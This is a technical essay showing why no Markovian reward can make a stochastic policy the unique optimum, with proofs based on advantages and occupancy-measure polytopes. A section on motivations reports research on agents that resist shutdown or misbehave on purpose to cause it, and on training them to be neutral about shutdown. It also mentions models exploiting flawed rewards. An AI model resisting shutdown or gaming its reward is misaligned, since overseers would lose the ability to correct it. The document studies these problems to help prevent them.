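# Whether a reward function can make a stochastic policy the unique optimum

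## Policies, rewards and what a unique optimum is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy picks at random with fixed probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors.

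No reward of the standard kind makes playing each move one third of the time an agent's only optimal policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note of this game in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. This is consistent with many rewards permitting an agent to play that way, and with some training runs ending there. The scope of the result depends on exactly what "reward" and "unique optimum" mean.

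### States, actions and returns

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a loop in which an agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. One of their examples is a retailer's inventory software, which observes the stock levels at midnight and decides how many units to order. The state must include enough information that, given the state and the action, nothing else about the past changes the probabilities or the reward.

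The definitions below follow Skalse and Abate, except that the reward may also depend on the next state.

- An MDP is a list (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ): the states, the actions, the probability τ(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the start distribution μ₀, the reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.
- A Markovian reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) for each state, action and next state. Nothing that happened earlier affects it.
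- A policy gives a probability π(a | s): how often the agent takes action a when it is in state s.
- The return of a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, is G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …, a total in which later rewards count for less.
- The value of a state is V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s], the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π.
- The Q-function is Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)], the average return of an agent that takes action a now and follows π from then on.
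- The expected return of a policy is J(π) = E[V^π(s₀)], with s₀ drawn from μ₀: one number for the whole policy.

The value of a state under a policy π is the average of the Q-values of its actions, weighted by the probability that π takes each one: V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a).

Writers differ on whether R may depend on the next state. The choice does not affect expected return because, as Puterman and Chan explain, averaging R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states leaves a function of state and action alone, with the same expected reward at every step. Restricting R to the present step matters much more. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give three reasons for studying rewards that ignore history. First, economists, biologists and others already use reward to measure the immediate worth of a state of affairs. Second, rewards that depend on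 whole histories are hard to learn, because the number of histories grows rapidly with their length. Third, Markovian rewards are standard in the field.

A policy is stochastic only if the agent itself chooses its action at random in some state. An MDP's start state and transitions may also be random, so an agent with a deterministic policy can still produce a different trajectory every time. Puterman and Chan also separate whether the agent chooses at random from what information it can use. A decision rule may depend on the current state alone or on the whole history, and in either case it may be deterministic or random, which gives four classes. Unless stated otherwise, "policy" here means a rule that depends only on the current state and stays the same over time.

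### Two actions and a wanted share

Nearly everything about the question already shows up in an MDP with one state and two actions, A and B, which pay r_A and r_B. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of choosing A. If the agent chooses once and the process ends, its expected return is

J(p) = p · r_A + (1 − p) · r_B.

With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, an agent that chooses between A and B with a fair coin earns 1.5 on average, and one that always picks A earns 2. If the agent faces the same choice forever, its expected discounted sum of rewards is J(p) multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. This factor is the same for every policy, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

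Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose A with probability q, where q is strictly between 0 and 1. The designer controls only r_A and r_B. Rock, paper, scissors is the same problem with three actions and a target probability of one third for each.

This small example also applies to longer problems. Puterman and Chan call the one-period problem a basic building block, because most of the algorithms in their book break a long problem into a series of linked one-period problems. In each state of a larger MDP, the Q-values of the actions take the place of r_A and r_B.

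### Optimal, uniquely optimal, and learned

A policy is optimal if no policy has a higher expected return. The phrase "optimal stochastic policy" can refer to any of three claims, some of which require much more of the reward than others.

The mildest requirement is that the stochastic policy be among the optimal ones. This is easy to arrange. If r_A = r_B = 1, then J(p) equals 1 for every p, so the wanted share q is optimal along with every other share. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows more generally that under a constant reward, every visit distribution (the discounted record of how often the agent is in each state) is optimal. It also proves that if the reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that it has more than one optimal visit distribution is zero. In the two-action example, a tie requires r_A and r_B to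 be exactly equal. People who write rewards by hand often produce exact ties, though. For example, a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one ties all the correct answers.

The stronger claim at issue here is that the stochastic policy is the unique optimum. In the two-action example, this means that J(q) is higher than J(p) for every p other than q. A tie is not enough, because an agent that always picks A would then do as well as one that mixes in the wanted proportion, and the reward would give it no reason to mix.

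In larger MDPs, a unique optimum is a policy whose expected return is higher than that of every policy that behaves differently in states it can reach. The definition leaves out unreachable states because a reward function shouldn't be faulted for failing to separate policies that differ only there. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states, the second of which the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in the second state earn the same return under every reward function.

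A reward function can always make a deterministic policy the unique optimum. Skalse and Abate give a reward of 0 for an action on the designer's list of good actions for that state, and −1 for any other. If the list has exactly one action for each state, an agent that follows it gets a total reward of 0, and an agent that departs from it with any positive probability, in any state it can reach, has an expected return below 0. In the two-action example, r_A = 0 and r_B = −1 make "always A" the only best policy, and swapping the numbers does the same for "always B". Skalse and Abate regard this version of the problem as "rather trivial" for that reason, and spend most of their paper on whether a reward can reproduce a complete ranking of policies. The difficulty arises with policies that choose A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

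Abel and colleagues separate the question of what the task is from the question of how to express it to the agent, and they treat reward as an answer to the second. They start from the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. In one of their versions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function realises the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy earns strictly less. They also consider a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in return as long as each beats every unacceptable one. When only one policy is acceptable, both standards require it to be the unique optimum. Abel and colleagues assume that the policies of interest are deterministic, so their theorems do not settle the case of rock, paper and scissors. Miura (2023), in *On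 the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies the same sort of problem for rewards with several components, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to set a chosen set of policies above the rest.

Whether training ends at a stochastic policy is a separate question from whether such a policy is optimal, because it depends on the algorithm and the run. Training may stop at p = 0.7 even though r_A is higher than r_B, because someone ended the run early. It may also finish at p = 1 even though the two actions have equal rewards.

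The choice of algorithm affects whether an agent learns a stochastic policy. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) wanted their agents to randomise, so they used REINFORCE, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. They avoided value-based methods, which estimate what each action is worth and in their standard versions cannot learn a stochastic policy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that basic policy gradient, the family that includes REINFORCE, loses diversity, and that Q-learning, a value-based method, mitigates the loss. The two results are compatible because the diversity in the planning experiments came from sampling outputs at random from the trained model's scores. Q-learning can leave several good actions with high scores, but the sampling step that the experimenter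 adds supplies the randomness. Neither result bears on which policy is the unique optimum. Abel and colleagues also set the learning process aside and ask only what the reward expresses.

### Why anyone wants an agent to randomise

The oldest reason to use a stochastic policy is to keep an opponent from exploiting a player's choices. Suppose the player chooses rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who notices can play paper every time, winning half of the rounds and losing a quarter. If the player instead chooses each move a third of the time, every reply is as likely to win as to lose, so the opponent can't gain an advantage. Game theorists call a plan that randomizes over moves a mixed strategy.

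A more recent reason comes from language models. A language model is a stochastic policy: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Many prompts have several good responses, and a user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Training on reward tends to narrow the range of responses, which is usually called mode collapse. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how optimising expected reward alone concentrates a model on a few high-reward responses, at the expense of others that are equally valid. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats the problem as well documented, and cites an observation by Yue and colleagues that training on automatically checkable rewards makes a model's solutions less varied.

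Researchers disagree about the cause of mode collapse. Some blame badly specified rewards, models that exploit flaws in the reward, or too strong a pull towards the model's earlier behaviour. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that these contribute, but argues that maximising expected return is itself a further cause. In the two-action example, if the answers earn 1 and 0.99, the only optimal policy gives the first answer every time, so collapse follows from the reward the designer chose. If both earn exactly 1, a varied policy is as good as a repetitive one, so any collapse must come from the training process.

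The third reason concerns shutdown. Some researchers worry that a capable agent with the wrong goals would resist being switched off. Thornley and colleagues propose training agents that have no preference about when shutdown comes, but still prefer better outcomes to worse ones among trajectories of the same length. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X with certainty, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Giving two trajectories of different lengths equal reward is therefore not enough to ensure that the agent lacks a preference, because an agent that always picks the longer one counts as preferring it.

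Their test case is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves and collects coins. A run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. If the reward is simply the coin's value, and later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, the best policy is to press every time. The target is to press in half of the runs. A reward of 1 for the best available coin at either length would remove the reason to press, but pressing half the time would then be no better than any other share. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) sets the same target for larger agents and for a language model. Both teams train with DReST, a reward that shrinks when the agent repeats a trajectory-length.

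The training target is an agent that reliably presses the button with probability one half. Thornley and colleagues argue that never pressing it would show a preference for early shutdown, and that a capable agent with this preference might try to bring shutdown about, for instance by misbehaving on purpose. They also argue that an agent trained to choose randomly whether to press the button would not choose randomly whether to resist its operators, because the random choice applies only between outcomes that are certain. In the real world every option carries some chance of several trajectory-lengths, and there, they argue, the agent would be neutral, meaning that it would never give anything up to make one length more likely than another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the benefit more narrowly, as the removal of one source of resistance to shutdown. The argument from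 random choice to neutrality needs further assumptions about how advanced agents choose, and gridworlds cannot test those assumptions.

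## Why a Markovian reward cannot single out a stochastic policy

In the two-action example, the expected return can be rearranged as

J(p) = r_B + p · (r_A − r_B),

which is a straight line in p with slope r_A − r_B. If r_A is higher, the line rises all the way and the only best policy is p = 1. If r_B is higher, the line falls and the only best policy is p = 0. If the two are equal, the line is flat and every p is optimal. So no choice of r_A and r_B makes a share strictly between 0 and 1 the unique optimum. Put another way, J(q) is a weighted average of r_A and r_B, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it.

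Rewarding actions in proportion to their target probabilities does not make the target policy optimal. Suppose a designer wants A in 70% of choices and B in the rest, and sets r_A = 7 and r_B = 3. The target policy then earns 0.7 · 7 + 0.3 · 3 = 5.8 per choice on average, while always choosing A earns 7.

The line can stay straight when the agent returns to the same choice again and again. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with a start state, a good state that pays 1 and a bad state that pays 0. One action leads from the start to the good state with probability g, and the other does so with probability 1 − g. From either state the agent goes back to the start and chooses again. If it takes the first action with probability p, its expected return is

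J(p) = γ / (1 − γ²) · [p · g + (1 − p) · (1 − g)].

The best p is 1 if g is above one half and 0 if g is below it. If g is exactly one half, every p is equally good.

When the agent makes choices in several states, the expected return is no longer a linear function of the policy's probabilities. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent may face a second choice after the first, and the expected return contains the product of the two probabilities. A nonlinear function can have its maximum at probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so these problems need a different argument.

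### The proof for any MDP

The proof uses advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action now and follow the policy afterwards than to follow the policy throughout:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, a policy that chooses A or B with equal probability earns 1.5 on average, so A has an advantage of 0.5 and B has an advantage of −0.5. These advantages average to zero. The same holds in every state of every MDP because V^π(s) is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities, so Σ_a π(a | s) A^π(s, a) = 0.

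Advantages also measure the difference in return between two policies. The performance difference lemma is that, for any policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A^π(s₀, a₀) + γA^π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^π(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the agent follows π′, and the advantages are relative to π. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), and proves a version for problems with a fixed number of steps.

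*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof of the discounted version of the lemma. The expected advantage at step t equals the expected value of R_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t), where R_t is the reward at that step. When these terms are multiplied by γ^t and summed over t, the value of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term left over at the last step goes to zero as the number of steps grows, because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards under π′, which averages to J(π′), minus the value of the start state under π, which averages to J(π). *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves a form of the lemma that also covers policies π′ that change over time.

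Now suppose that π is an optimal policy.

1. No action has a positive advantage in a state that π can reach. Suppose action a had one in state s. An agent could then always take a in s and follow π everywhere else. It would still reach s with positive probability, because it behaves exactly like π until it first arrives there. By the lemma it would gain something at each visit to s and nothing on average elsewhere, so it would earn more than an optimal policy, which is impossible.
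2. Every action that π uses in such a state has an advantage of exactly zero. The advantages average to zero under π and none of them is positive. If π used an action with a negative advantage, the average would be below zero.
3. Any policy that uses only actions that π uses earns the same return as π. An agent following it never leaves the states that π can reach, so every advantage in the lemma's sum is zero.

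Suppose π randomises between two actions in some state it can reach. By step 3, a policy that always takes one of those actions there and matches π everywhere else earns the same return, yet it differs from π in a state π can reach. So π is not the unique optimum, and any unique optimum must be deterministic in every state it reaches.

Step 3 also implies that if an optimal policy mixes two actions in each of three states, all eight ways of choosing one of those actions in each state give the same return, and so does mixing them in any other proportions.

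*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that when the reward is drawn at random, two actions with different effects almost never tie, because their values would have to match exactly. A typical reward therefore has a single optimal pattern of visits, which a deterministic policy can produce.

### Which sets of policies a reward can make optimal

In an appendix (Proposition 1), Skalse and Abate describe which sets of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for a Markovian reward. Each such set is defined by a non-empty set o(s) of allowed actions for each state s, and consists of all the policies that take only allowed actions. Conversely, for every set defined this way, some Markovian reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

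The first half of the proof starts with a list of allowed actions for each state. A reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the policies that take only listed actions optimal. The second half starts with any reward. All its optimal policies share the same Q-function, Q*. If o(s) is the set of actions with the highest Q* in state s, the optimal policies are exactly those that take only actions in o(s).

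Rock, paper, scissors has one state and seven non-empty sets of allowed moves. Three sets contain a single move and give one policy each. Three contain two moves and give every mixture of the two. The seventh contains all three moves and gives every policy. Only the seventh set gives the policy of playing each move a third of the time, and it also gives every other policy, so that policy is never the unique optimum. Skalse and Abate draw this corollary and a similar one about the task of always going in the same direction, where the problem is mixtures of acceptable policies.

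The proposition's wording needs correcting. Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one that maximises J, the average return from the start distribution. J does not depend on what a policy would do in states it never reaches, so both halves of the proposition can fail under this definition.

The first half fails in the environment that Abel and colleagues describe, where the agent never reaches the second of two states. Suppose only one action is allowed in the second state. The reward penalises the other action, but no agent ever incurs the penalty, so policies that would take the forbidden action there also maximise J.

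An example illustrates the second half. An agent can either stop and receive 1 or continue to a second state, where a good action gives a total return of 1 and a bad action gives 0. A policy that stops is optimal whatever it would do in the second state, so some optimal policies choose the bad action there. Other optimal policies continue. But a policy that continues and then takes the bad action earns 0, so no list of allowed actions in each state can describe the set of optimal policies.

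The proposition is correct if "optimal" means what Grand-Clément calls uniformly optimal, which describes a policy that earns the highest possible return from every start distribution. Grand-Clément compares this with subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires good play even in parts of a game that the players never reach. If the start distribution gives every state some probability, policies that maximise J are also uniformly optimal. The result about rock, paper, scissors holds under either definition because the game has only one state and the agent starts in it. The proof from advantages also holds under either definition because it concerns only states that the policy reaches.

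The converse also holds, because the 0 and −1 reward can make any deterministic policy the unique optimum. So a stationary policy can be the unique optimum of a Markovian reward exactly when it is deterministic in every state it reaches.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable rewards for sets of deterministic policies using linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The inequalities require an acceptable policy to beat the policies that differ from an acceptable one by exactly one action. This approach fails for a stochastic target. In the two-action example, making the share q the unique optimum would require J(q) to exceed both r_A and r_B, and no values of r_A and r_B satisfy both conditions.

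### Random rewards and rewards that depend on the past

Making the reward random does not make the optimal policy random, because expected return depends only on the mean reward. If action A gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability and action B always gives 1, the best policy is to choose A every time, just as it would be if A always gave 2.

The same is true if the designer draws a whole reward function at random and never reveals it. Suppose the designer is equally likely to give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, or the reverse. An agent that can't find out which case it is in gets an average reward of one half from either action, so choosing by a fair coin does no better than always choosing A. Randomising could help if someone set the rewards after learning how the agent chooses, but a reward function is fixed in advance.

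A reward that depends on the past is not Markovian, but it still can't single out a stochastic policy if the agent sees everything the reward depends on. We can build a new MDP whose states are the histories of the old one, where each step adds the action and the next state to the history. The reward is Markovian in the new MDP because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The proof from advantages applies without change, because it needs bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 but not a finite number of states. Any unique optimum is therefore deterministic after every history it can reach.

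Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and earns 1 each time its choice differs from the previous one. A small bonus for starting with A breaks the tie between the two alternating sequences, so the unique optimum is A, B, A, B and so on. Choosing by a fair coin would earn only one half per step on average after the first. The alternating agent chooses A half of the time, as the designer may have wanted, but it is completely predictable. That may be good enough for a user who wants varied output, but a fixed cycle is useless in rock, paper, scissors because an opponent can learn it.

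*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a less artificial case, in which an agent makes several attempts and only the best one counts. In one of its examples, a safe action almost always yields a reward of one half, and a risky action yields 1 a quarter of the time. With one attempt left, the agent should take the risky action if an earlier attempt yielded one half, because another safe attempt can't improve the result. If every earlier attempt yielded nothing, the safe action is better. The agent has to remember its results, but it doesn't need to randomise. The paper sets stochastic policies aside because the objective is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the policy's probabilities when the others stay fixed.

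A reward can express more tasks when the state includes the past. For example, Abel and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward cannot express the task of taking a different action in each of two states, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing new states resolves this counterexample. If the state records the agent's first action, the agent can learn to do the opposite in the second state. The policy it learns still assigns one definite action to each history.

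All of this assumes that the agent sees the history. If it doesn't, its best available policy may be stochastic, as *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows for some agents that act on the current state alone. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that even an agent that only partially observes the state has an optimal stationary policy that is deterministic wherever its observation identifies the state.

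### The classical theorem and how far it extends

These results rest on a textbook theorem that an MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Puterman and Chan state that if the number of steps is fixed in advance, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the time. If the process goes on forever, they state that some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary under several optimality criteria, and that no policy that uses memory or randomness does better. Grand-Clément proves the discounted case for finitely many states and actions, and calls it the "fundamental theorem of MDPs".

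The proof starts from the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max_a E[R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

in which the best value of a state is the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Grand-Clément shows that exactly one function v solves it. If one puts any two candidate functions into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times as much as the candidates did, so repeating the step drives all candidates to the same answer. Allowing the agent to randomise would not raise the right-hand side, because a weighted average of several numbers is never higher than the largest of them. A policy that picks a maximising action in each state therefore earns v from every start.

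Policies that use memory cannot do better than v(s) either. If an agent follows such a policy for one step from s and then stops, receiving v(s′) as a final reward, its total is at most v(s) whatever its history, because v(s) is the best one-step result. Repeating the argument over many steps shows that the policy's return is at most v(s) plus a remainder that shrinks towards zero.

The theorem also gives a shorter proof that no stochastic policy is the unique optimum. If one were, no deterministic policy would be optimal, which would contradict the theorem. Unlike the argument from advantages, this proof doesn't show which policies tie. But it applies to any problem with a deterministic optimum, including those without a discount factor.

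A deterministic optimum also exists in many problems with infinitely many actions. *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) cites a theorem that covers problems with finitely many states, a compact set of actions (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, inclusive), and rewards and transition probabilities that vary continuously. Some condition like compactness is necessary. If an agent may choose any number strictly below 1 and receives that number as its reward, no policy is optimal, because there is always a better one. Choosing at random doesn't help, since any mixture of numbers below 1 also averages to less than 1.

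*Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) likewise notes that optimal policies can be deterministic under mild continuity conditions, but it studies stochastic ones because they make training by gradient methods possible. Puterman and Chan mention that some learning algorithms use randomised policies in a similar way. Randomness can therefore be useful while an agent is learning, even if the best policy is deterministic. Outside training, it can be a nuisance. In medical treatment, for example, Grand-Clément notes that it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a decision depends partly on a random number generator.

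Other ways of scoring a history lead to the same result. Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, considers finite MDPs and lists five scores under which some optimal policy is always deterministic and stationary:

- the discounted sum of rewards,
- the total reward,
- the long-run average reward,
- the highest reward that keeps recurring, a measure of peak performance,
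- the parity payoff, which computer scientists use to encode logical requirements. Each transition carries a whole number, and the score is 1 if the highest number that recurs forever is odd, and 0 otherwise.

Gimbert explains several of these cases with two properties. A score is prefix-independent if changing a finite stretch at the start of a history never changes the score. It is submixing if interleaving two histories never produces a higher score than the better of the two. Gimbert proves that any score with both properties has a deterministic stationary optimum in every finite MDP.

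The long-run average shows why the second property matters. However an agent alternates between a stream of rewards of 2 and a stream of rewards of 1, its average lies between 1 and 2, so staying with the better stream would do at least as well. This is the two-action example with streams in place of single rewards. The discounted sum is not prefix-independent, since early rewards count for most of it, so it needs the separate proof from the Bellman equation.

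The two properties also guarantee that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for a score that might seem to favour mixing. Gimbert defines this score as a compromise between the highest and lowest rewards that keep recurring, for a controller that wants good peaks without very bad troughs.

Gimbert also states that if a score always has a deterministic stationary optimum, then so does any increasing function of it. This is too broad. It holds for scores with the two properties, because an increasing function preserves both, but it fails for the discounted sum. Leaving discounting aside, suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then arrives in the same state either way. It can stop, or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, and it succeeds if its total is at least 1. An agent that knows its total should stop if it has 1 and gamble if it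 has 0, which succeeds three times in four. An agent that sees only the current state succeeds half of the time, whether it stops, gambles or mixes the two. The best policy here has to remember the total so far, but it is still deterministic.

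## Why mixtures of optimal policies stay optimal

Expected return is always linear in the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, though not always in the agent's action probabilities. Plotting policies by these shares gives a solid with flat sides and sharp corners. This shape explains why a stochastic policy is never the only optimum, and why a reward can't express some tasks that don't involve randomness.

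### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Discounting can be treated as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends after each step and a new run begins from the start distribution. Then ρ(s, a) is the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in s and takes a.

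The expected return is the total of these shares multiplied by the rewards:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the average reward over the possible next states. The rewards act like fixed prices and the shares like quantities, so J is linear in ρ.

Some lists of shares are impossible, because an agent can't spend time in a state without getting there. The shares must be non-negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy a flow constraint:

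Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) τ(s′ | s, a).

The left side is the share of time in s′. On the right, the term with μ₀ counts the runs that begin in s′, and the sum counts arrivals from the previous step. Adding up the constraints for all states shows that the shares total 1. If the agent maximizes long-run average reward, there are no restarts, so the μ₀ term disappears and a separate equation has to fix the total. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works out that case.

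Any list of shares that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, and there is a simple formula for the policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b).

The probability of taking a in s is the fraction of the time in s that ρ assigns to a. If ρ assigns no time to s, the policy can take any action there. Once the policy's action probabilities are fixed, the flow constraints have exactly one solution, because γ is below 1. Both ρ and the policy's own occupancy measure satisfy these constraints, so they are equal, and the policy produces ρ.

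The flow constraints hold even for a policy that uses memory, since the next state depends only on the current state and action. So every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and earns the same return under every Markovian reward. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof to Borkar (1988), and *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) takes a version of the formula from Feinberg and Rothblum. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, note that for countable sets of states and actions, textbooks have reported the equivalence for decades.

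### Corners and faces

In a finite MDP, the constraints on occupancy measures are finitely many linear equations and inequalities, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. For rock, paper, scissors, the polytope is a triangle. Each corner represents always playing the same move, and the centre represents playing each move a third of the time.

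The corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves. A corner is a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. Suppose the measure of a deterministic policy lay strictly between two others. Wherever it is zero, both of the others must also be zero, because non-negative numbers average to zero only if they are all zero. The other two policies would then take the same actions as the deterministic one in every state it reaches, so all three measures would be the same.

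Conversely, each corner is the only maximum under some reward. By the classical theorem, some deterministic policy is optimal under that reward, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure. Because this half of the proof relies on the theorem, using it to establish the theorem would be circular.

Suppose an optimal measure ρ lies strictly between ρ₁ and ρ₂. Since J is linear, J(ρ) is a weighted average of J(ρ₁) and J(ρ₂). Neither can be higher than J(ρ), so both must equal it. An optimal point that is not a corner is therefore never the only optimum. This applies to any optimal policy that randomises in a state it reaches, because its measure is never a corner. The set of optimal points is always a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger flat side or the whole polytope.

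Each policy for rock, paper, scissors is a point in a triangle, and the set of policies that a reward makes optimal is always one of the three corners, one of the three edges or the whole triangle. The policy at the centre, which plays each move with equal probability, is only in the last of these sets, so any reward that makes it optimal makes every other policy optimal too.

With infinitely many states, the set of occupancy measures may have infinitely many corners, but it is still convex, so it contains every point between any two of its points. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the faces of this set for a class of processes that eventually stop.

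### Two ways of mixing policies

An initial mixture draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout, while a per-state mixture randomises again at every state. J is linear in the weights of an initial mixture but usually not in those of a per-state mixture.

Suppose an agent has up to two choices between A and B. If it picks B at the start, the run ends and it gets nothing. If it picks A, it moves to a second state, where A pays 1 and B pays nothing. It therefore earns 1 only by picking A both times. If it picks A with probability p at the start and with probability q in the second state, then, leaving discounting aside,

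J = pq.

The policy (1, 0) picks A and then B, and earns 0. The policy (0, 1) picks B at the start, and also earns 0. An initial mixture of the two earns 0 as well, because whichever policy the agent draws earns 0. But the even per-state mixture, which picks A with probability one half in each state, earns 1/4, because it sometimes picks A at the start, as (1, 0) does, and then A in the second state, as (0, 1) does.

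The product arises because the agent reaches the second state only if it picked A at the start. The occupancy measure for A in that state, the share of time the agent spends picking A there, is therefore proportional to pq. J is linear in that share, which is not linear in p and q.

An initial mixture also has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, as *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves for collections of policies in general. In this example, the matching stationary policy is (1/2, 0), not (1/2, 1/2), because the half of the runs that reach the second state all follow (1, 0), which picks B there.

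If the agent's probabilities move in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its return rises from 0 to 1/4 and falls back to 0. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that, in general, the path of values between two policies may curve and may both rise and fall. The exception is when the policies differ in only one state, in which case the values of all states move along a straight line, though not at a constant speed.

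Ortner (2005), in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, gives an exact formula for mixing in one state when the agent cares about its long-run average reward. Suppose two policies have average rewards V₁ and V₂, differ only in state s, and spend shares x₁ and x₂ of their time there. If an agent takes the first policy's action in s with probability λ and the second policy's action otherwise, its average reward is

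V = [λx₂V₁ + (1 − λ)x₁V₂] / [λx₂ + (1 − λ)x₁].

For example, let x₁ be one half, x₂ one quarter and λ one half. The formula gives V = V₁/3 + 2V₂/3, even though the agent chooses the two actions equally often. The agent takes two steps on average to return to s after the first policy's action and four after the second's, so it spends twice as much time on the consequences of the second action.

The formula also works for discounted rewards if one adds the imaginary restarts, and it applies to occupancy measures as well as returns. If a policy mixes two actions in a state it reaches, its occupancy measure therefore lies strictly between those of two other policies. This proves, without the classical theorem, that the policy is not at a corner.

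### Why optimal policies are different

Any per-state mixture of policies that are optimal from every state is also optimal. These policies share the same Q-function, Q*, and take only actions with the highest Q* in each state, so a mixture of them does too. Mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes the return because each policy takes a suboptimal action in a different state, and a mixture can avoid both of these actions in some runs.

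The condition "from every state" is necessary. Recall the agent that can stop and receive 1, or continue to a second state where a good action gives 1 and a bad action gives 0. Consider two policies:

- One stops, but would take the bad action in the second state.
- The other continues and takes the good action.

Both policies earn 1 from the start state, so both are optimal there. A policy that mixes them evenly at each state stops half of the time and takes the bad action in half of the remaining runs, so it earns only 3/4 on average. Picking one of the two at random at the start and following it throughout still earns 1, because expected return is linear in the probabilities of picking each policy.

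*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) has a lemma that the set of all optimal policies is the convex hull of the deterministic optimal policies, meaning all their weighted averages. If the averages are taken state by state, the lemma is true when "optimal" means optimal from every state, as it does in the RL Theory lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*. The example above shows that it fails when policies only have to be optimal from the start.

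Ortner proves that mixtures of optimal policies stay optimal for long-run average reward in unichain MDPs, using "unichain" to mean that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. Ortner first shows that if two deterministic policies are optimal, so is any policy that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest. The proof starts with two policies that differ in two states, calculates the long-run share of time spent in each state under all four combinations, and extends the result to any number of states by induction. To add randomness, Ortner treats a mixture of actions in one state as a new action and applies the formula for policies that differ in one state to each state in turn.

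The theorem still holds if the agent changes its proportions from visit to visit. Ortner's motivation was an algorithm that keeps recalculating the best policy from its estimates. If several policies are optimal, the algorithm may switch between them irregularly, and the theorem guarantees that its average reward is still optimal.

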